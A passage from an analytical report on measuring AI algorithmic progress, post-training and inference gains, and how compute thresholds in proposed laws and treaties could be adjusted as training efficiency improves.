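Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from removing junk from its training text. A large one can handle messy text, and strict filtering may leave it so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. They also think that compute savings understate what model research achieved, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. A recipe that makes a 10²⁶ FLOP run possible might show no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

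### Where the two methods agree and clash

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained designs, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fit to text-prediction scores, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fit to time horizons | 3.5× |
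| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fit to frontier capability scores, without distilled models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher | Catch-up to fixed scores, 2023–2025, with distilled models | 16× median, 57× weighted mean |

For pretraining, the experiments and the 2024 fit give similar rates of progress, about twofold to threefold a year. The agreement is partly coincidental, because the experiments cover different years and different sources of progress. Patel and Han's oldest recipe already uses a transformer, so their total excludes the switch to transformers, the biggest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' list. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that better data was worth at most a factor of three, a quarter of what Patel and Han measured.

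The explanations also conflict. The equation in the 2024 paper describes a steady flow of improvements that would have continued regardless of computing budgets. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, a few breakthroughs produced most of the gains, and they became more valuable because companies kept building larger models.

None of the experiments covers reasoning training or other gains made after pretraining, which probably explains part of why their rates fall below the higher estimates. Scher's figures include those gains, but the public compute totals behind them mostly omit post-training compute. The experimental rates are therefore more like a lower bound than a best guess for recent frontier models. Anson Ho's 80% range for software progress, including post-training, is 2× to 50× per year.

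### Gains that grow with scale

When a method's benefit grows with compute, part of the efficiency gain A in E = C × A comes from C itself. Let s be the percentage by which A rises when compute rises by 1%. Measured in logarithms,

growth in A = growth from new methods + s × growth in C

Suppose a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP and by a factor of 30 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Then s is about 0.24. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, measured efficiency would rise by nearly half every year even if nobody developed another method. An analyst who sees only dates, compute and scores would record this rise as software progress, but the rise would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing.

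Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much this matters, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold. Its doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the one-time switch to transformers.

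The true effect may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7 and 20 times that rise with compute.

The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to improve over time. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year because LSTMs fall further behind as training compute increases. The advantage over ordinary transformers does not grow, because it is assumed to be a constant factor of two.

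Significant progress could continue even if the supply of new chips stopped. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new methods possible that work only at that scale. Labs have had little time to explore the methods that today's clusters allow, so a freeze on new chips could begin with many of them still undiscovered.

Finding such a method may take very little computing. Sanderson and colleagues put the training compute for the smaller of the two original transformers at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about two hours and twenty minutes. A company would get the full benefit when it used the method on a large cluster it already had.

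### Why these estimates come too late for an alarm

Every estimate from past models needs a capability score and the amount of training compute. Outsiders usually learn the score when a company releases a model, but they may never learn the compute. A catch-up line needs at least two models: the first to reach an ability and a later one that reaches it with less compute. If a lab makes a leap in capability but keeps the model for internal use, none of these data sets will include that model.

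The fits are also too imprecise to show a sudden change. Ho and colleagues warn that theirs cannot give reliable results over short periods. They tested whether progress had sped up after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the transformer appeared, stood out clearly, and they describe the test as too weak to rule out smaller changes. They estimate the benefit of the transformer, one of the field's biggest breakthroughs, at 7.2 times, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Nearly seven years after it appeared, the interval around that estimate still spanned a factor of 14, from 3.3 to 45.7.

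The noise is worse over shorter periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute by outside estimates. Anson Ho notes that this implies a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 240 million-fold. OpenAI might have found something important that month, xAI might have trained wastefully, or the compute estimates might be wrong. A detection system that treated such pairs as capability jumps would raise alarms constantly.

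Retraining experiments have a different delay, because outsiders can test only the recipes that companies publish. Patel and Han's comparison appeared in September 2026 and ends with public recipes from 2025. Cost is a minor obstacle, since one H100 can complete a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours, so a lab could compare last quarter's recipe with its current one at any time. It would have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a method that helps only large models can look useless or even harmful in a small test.

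## Gains made after pretraining on the same base model

These estimates require much less guesswork when the two models being compared share a base model or have base models that predict text equally well. Any gap in their scores should then come from what the developer did after pretraining. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the developer found a better method or just used more compute.

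### Converting gains into compute

Benchmarks don't share a unit. Ten more percentage points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten more on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, get around this by converting each improvement into training compute. They take the score that a model trained with compute C reaches when it uses some technique. Then they estimate C′, the compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the technique:

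compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 40% of a set of maths problems on its own and 60% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 60%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Published results rarely include a model that exactly matches the improved model's score, so Davidson and colleagues often gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute.

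Their survey covers tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that run a model in steps or coordinate copies of it), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. These are some of the results:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost as a share of pretraining compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | > 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | 0.1% | unchanged |
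| Asking the model to think step by step | > 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | > 10 on coding | none | about 80× |
| A verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | > 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | about 5 on science and engineering, > 67 on maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |

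Most of the gains they found were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. But they ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains are also narrow. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on that skill but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. More pretraining helps with almost everything, so a fivefold gain on one test is worth less than a training run five times as large.

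### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models, helped with a much wider range of tasks. The clearest evidence is in Kaplan's charts, which compare OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, 机器之心 reports, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149.

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart, equals about 1.6 years of progress at 14 points a year. But that rate is based partly on reasoning models, including o1 and o3, so it already includes some of the gain being measured. The same gap equals almost four years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning.

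According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many of its own benchmarks to the index, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The difference is small for these models, which score 142.7 (o1) and 147.1 (o3) on the public index. A bigger uncertainty is whether the models share a base. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it is very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1. The comparison still works if the two bases were equally good. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a newer base could have been better at other things.

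Epoch AI also estimated how much pretraining compute the first step, from GPT-4o to o1, was worth by fitting a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on that benchmark. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

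Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute for o1's reasoning training, and the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores. A compute record would hardly show such a gain. If a base model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning training on this scale would raise the total to 5.5 × 10²⁵ at most, still well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. On these benchmarks, the resulting model would perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold.

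### How reinforcement learning produced the gain

The developer starts with problems whose solutions software can check, such as maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, reasoning step by step, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns methods that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

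DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained base model. Over 8,000 rounds, its score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71%, according to Epoch AI. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

The model could already solve one problem in ten at the start, so the training partly turned occasional success into routine success. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues more broadly that the techniques developers add later mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, gains on any one base model should eventually run out.

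Reasoning training works best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and very little on tests of creative writing or guessing a photograph's location. Benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, so an index that combines them may overstate how much reasoning training helps with other work.

Gains of this kind have continued since o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose bases predicted text equally well, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to the leading companies' closed models.

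The gains may also have reached different labs at different times. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still growing in late 2026, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people credit the later speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If so, a jump at one lab may only mean that it has caught up with a method its competitor already had.

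### More computing for each answer

More inference compute can also improve the results of a finished model, and for repeated attempts the gain is easy to calculate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running a program's tests. Developers can also set up copies of a model as a team of agents that divide up a task, keep notes and learn from failed attempts.

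*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how four agent systems improved as they used between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because if one run makes 10 attempts and another makes 100, the best of all 110 is ten times as likely to come from the larger run.

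The agents kept improving across the whole range, but eventually each tenfold increase added less than 400 points. Beyond that point, starting fresh sessions was a better use of tokens than continuing an old one. The point at which this happened varied by system and task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models under identical conditions. The tests allowed far more computing than most published ones do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the budget was 5 million tokens instead of the typical 64,000. Scores there and on several other benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budgets, and the newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. A test with a small budget could therefore miss part of a jump. In half of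 the main runs, however, the testers told the model whether each submission was correct, which users often can't do.

### Why training thresholds don't count it

Letting a model reason longer and sample repeatedly can make it more capable without adding to its training compute, so a threshold on training compute can't detect the gain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

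Counting inference compute toward the legal total wouldn't easily solve this. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a task of 100 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A single dangerous task of that length would barely change the total, while a million harmless ones would use more compute than the training run.

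Tools built around a model can make it more capable after pretraining. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to other software. Anyone with access to a model can build a tool like that, so the gains may not come from the model's developer. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that far more people could afford to improve a frontier model this way than could afford to train one.

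### Better methods or uncounted compute

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning can both use a lot of compute, so "software progress" may be the wrong name for some of these gains. Of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, 15.5 came with o1 and 6.5 with o3. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that the company increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude as it scaled up reinforcement learning for o3. At least some of the last 6.5 points therefore came from additional compute.

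The larger first step is harder to explain that way, because a training run at most a tenth larger can't by itself account for a tenfold gain. But o1 also used more inference compute than GPT-4o, and Epoch AI could separate the effects of training and longer reasoning only for Anthropic's models. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without long reasoning. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each. The longer reasoning took 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

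Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 was essentially Claude 3.5 with reasoning training. Anthropic's charts later supported this assumption by showing the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for both models.

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning help to distinguish a better method from a larger budget. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C grows on a logarithmic scale:

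R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings the model halfway between them, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 80%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP gives a score of 50%. Ten times the compute raises it to about 75%, and another tenfold increase adds only 5 points. A better method that lowers C_mid to 10²³ FLOP also reaches about 75%, using the original 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who sees only the final score can't tell whether the developer used more compute or a better method.

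*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most training runs end long before the plateau, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits them well, as does a curve that levels off. Both predicted maths scores reliably at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning scores. A lab could use such a curve to predict the gain from doubling its reinforcement learning compute, and attribute a much larger gain to better methods.

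This works only if C includes all the compute used. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that grades attempts, and Epoch AI notes that regulators' totals omit the compute needed to build it. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as all of pretraining.

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, a lab would have to train the same base model with its old and new reinforcement learning recipes at several compute budgets, counting the compute used for grading and data generation. It would then test both versions across the same range of inference budgets. Outsiders can already do part of this testing while the older model remains available. For example, the Claude comparison didn't test Claude 3.5 with as many tokens as Claude 3.7 used for long reasoning, but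 testers could do this by giving Claude 3.5 repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of matched budgets. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, the measured gain from better methods will depend on the budget, and a comparison at one budget could make the gain look much too small.

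## Compute thresholds adjusted for efficiency

A lab can measure how much its methods have improved by comparing its old and new training recipes at the same amounts of compute, but a law that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP does not adjust for that improvement. Lawmakers could lower the threshold as methods improve, or rely on it less.

### Lowering the threshold by decision

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments regulate large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

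Lowering a compute threshold once offsets efficiency gains only temporarily. A cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP offsets about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, one year if it rises tenfold each year, and less than seven months if it rises sixtyfold each year. So it matters who can lower the threshold again, and how quickly. In California, only the legislature can lower it. The European Commission can update its threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't need full approval from the European Parliament, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

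Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to pause large training runs worldwide. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the compute threshold. The panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Test scores wouldn't trigger a pause directly, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

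This could make the threshold very unstable. A panel that followed the record mechanically would have cut it about tenfold in the week between the releases of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin while tests remain imprecise. The panel would also need compute figures for efficient models, but their developers may not have to report anything because these models are below the current threshold.

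### A threshold that falls by formula

A law could also set the schedule in advance. If the threshold starts at C₀ and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Barnett cites published estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. Across that range, a legal threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP ends up at very different levels after three years of decline. The last two columns assume H100s running at 40% of peak speed and renting for $2 an hour.

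| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Threshold after three years | Chip-hours to reach it | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 million | $5 million |
| 10× | 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 60× | about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 320 | $640 |

In the first case, the law would still apply mainly to AI labs and well-funded startups. In the last case, anyone could cross the threshold by renting one H100 for two weeks. A gaming graphics card a fifth as fast would take a little over two months, so the law could apply to thousands of students and hobbyists.

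The highest and lowest estimates of g differ by a factor of 20, and the difference compounds, so the thresholds they imply differ by a factor of 20 after one year, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. Dangerous models fall outside the rules if lawmakers choose too low a value of g, and regulators spend their time on harmless models if the value is too high.

If a threshold is meant to keep covering the same abilities, g should reflect catch-up progress, which Scher put at 16-fold a year on the median line. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 2 × 10²² FLOP after three years. But Scher's estimate comes from large commercial models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had improved much less for small training runs. A formula fitted to large models could therefore greatly overstate what someone can do with a single chip.

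A falling threshold also treats models trained with old methods as if they had been trained with new ones. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, seven times the threshold in the table's middle row. The model will be no more capable when that threshold applies, and anyone can already download it.

### Effective compute and the largest training runs

Under a threshold in effective compute, a company using new methods could have to report a model when a company using old methods and the same amount of compute would not. Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is the training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods relative to a set of reference methods. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One uses the reference methods, so A is 1 and its model stays below the threshold. The other uses methods that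 are ten times as efficient, so its model's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company has to report it.

This works only if A is specific to each company. With a single value for the whole industry, C × A > C₀ is the same condition as C > C₀ / A, which is the falling threshold again. Each company would have to measure its own A, and would have a reason to choose an older recipe as the baseline that made its progress look small. An auditor would need access to the recipes as well as the compute records.

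A relative threshold requires no estimate of efficiency. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If that run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continued, the threshold would rise 125-fold in three years. It would never reach hobbyists, but it would be poor at catching a jump on fixed hardware, because better methods can make a small training run produce a more capable model than a large one. In this example, it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

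### Limits on post-training and capability

A separate limit on post-training would make reasoning training visible even when it barely changes total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in several proposed international agreements, including one by Scher and colleagues that would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

For a base model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute would exceed this limit fiftyfold. Teaching the model to use tools might take only 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for Toolformer. That would be 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the limit. Another proposal, by Miotti and colleagues, would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, however little compute they take, so someone would have to judge whether a modification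 had increased capability.

A law could also set its threshold as a capability score. On the public ECI, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, so a threshold of 145 would have covered o3 but not o1. The score would reflect gains from data, algorithms and post-training without anyone having to separate them. But a developer learns the score only after training the model, and it varies with the testers' methods. A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year as cheaper ones reached it. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, but doesn't propose a number.

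### Company size and the dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

Laws can also attach duties to companies instead of individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggests, for example, cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic's 2026 framework combines company size with compute. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

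Once a developer meets both conditions, its six-monthly risk report would have to cover all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. If a large lab released a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would therefore appear in the report.

The 10²⁵ figure became contentious in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that large labs could absorb the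 cost of compliance more easily than small ones (reported in EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, but McCandlish disclosed four days later that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases took less than 10²⁶, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. This makes the comparison with leading models seem weaker. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ to spare startups would also exempt most of Anthropic's models, unless the law covered them in some other way.

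Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer very expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The size condition in Anthropic's framework is the obvious reply to his point, because a startup with $20 million in revenue could train such a model without meeting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the two conditions together cover only a few companies.

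That reply works only if the bill keeps the condition. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Even with the condition, some of Sacks's objection would still hold, because a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that trained one mid-sized model for its own product would meet the same test as a frontier lab.

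At the other end, a startup with very efficient methods could build a dangerous model without meeting the size condition.

AI safety advocates attacked the bill for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI while never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would then require another act of Congress. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, including the language on state laws. Relying on Congress to update a compute threshold could be a problem, because the number could be out of date by a factor of a thousand if a change took three years.

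### Thresholds in proposed treaties

The thresholds in treaty proposals differ by similar factors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify compute thresholds. These four are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, who argues against building AI that can replace humans. Some of the proposals also limit a cluster's computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second corresponds to about a thousand H100s at peak speed.

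| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, prohibited above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, prohibited above 10²⁰ |

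The thresholds for a ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold gap that equals three years of efficiency gains at tenfold a year, or more than six at threefold. By Sacks's figure, the highest threshold would allow models about as large as today's leading ones, while the lowest would rule out anything close to them.

A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

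At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The container would take less than ten months to do the same. A secret project could therefore break Scher and colleagues' ban with equipment that satellites can't reliably identify. However, the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies might do better, especially with help from whistleblowers.

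Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring registered ones would still work at lower thresholds, but at greater cost. The main difficulty is finding existing chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Another option is to slow efficiency gains. Scher and colleagues' plan would restrict research that reduces the compute needed to train dangerous models. Barnett thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track the relatively few researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This monitoring would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

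### What a moving threshold can catch

A schedule based on public estimates can follow steady progress, but it can't respond to a jump that nobody outside the lab knows about. If the schedule assumes that efficiency triples every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls by about 9% in the first month. If a lab secretly makes its methods ten times as efficient during that month, it can train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, while the threshold is still above 9 × 10²⁵. The threshold would take another two years to fall to 10²⁵. Lowering it fast enough to cover the lab's model would also cover a great many ordinary models.

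Lowering a training threshold doesn't address capability gains from better ways of running a finished model. Barnett notes that dangerous gains from inference might need so much computing power that they are practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That may be true of running millions of tasks at once, but a single task of 100 million tokens might take only about 14 hours on one H100.

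Aguirre's plan would count inference as well as training. The method in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* starts from one of a model's outputs and traces back the computations that contributed to it. On a broad reading, this would include the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train any larger model it learned from, which most totals for distilled models omit. The figure would still be low for a model made more capable by a better algorithm.

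Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, the threshold halves every two months, so a model could be exempt when its developer plans the training run and covered when the run ends. Fixing the threshold at the start of each run would solve that problem, but not the problem of models that people have already downloaded. And if officials keep revising g as new estimates appear, companies can't rely much on even a published schedule.

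A reporting rule may not need much of this complexity. If the aim is to tell regulators about the most capable current models, the threshold doesn't need to fall whenever an older ability becomes achievable on cheaper hardware. Setting the threshold once a year might be enough, particularly if the reporting duties also cover everything else a large developer releases. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have caught the leading models of 2026, while 10²⁶ may have missed some.

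A treaty that prohibits dangerous models can't rely on this argument. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it, and each gain in efficiency increases the number of people who can train one like it.

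## Capability indices and time horizons measured over time

Outsiders can test a released model without knowing how much compute or which methods went into it. To see whether progress has sped up, they need a scale that stays useful for years, which is hard to make because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different papers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating the students' abilities and the papers' difficulties together. The ECI, which Epoch AI compiles from 41 benchmarks, works the same way. If two models took different benchmarks, other models that took both provide the link. The method assumes that

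expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r × (S − d)))

S is the model's capability (its ECI), d is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and r sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the scores at once gives the best estimates of S, d and r, with a range of plausible values for each.

Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

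The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, two models released nearly fourteen months apart. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a year's progress would take a model from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI but only from 50% to 75% on WeirdML. Epoch AI calculates the index without release dates or compute figures, so the method itself can't create a trend over time.

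Some of the scores are quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval extends about three points either way, and three points is about two and a half months of progress. The two previous records were only 1 and 4 points below Claude Fable 5's score.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that tests working out where photographs were taken. A jump in one narrow skill, such as hacking, might barely change the index.

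### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a trend break by fitting two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and letting a computer choose where they met. The lines met in April 2024, and the later one was 1.95 times as steep. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by about 8 points a year before that month and 15 afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more thoroughly by fitting eight curves to early models and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. In the best fit, reasoning models followed a separate line that started higher than the line for other models and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

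The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration are weighted heavily towards maths and programming, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

Reasoning models are the usual explanation, but OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The estimate could be off by a few months, or another cause may already have been contributing. Developers were also using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning around the same time, and the index can't separate these causes.

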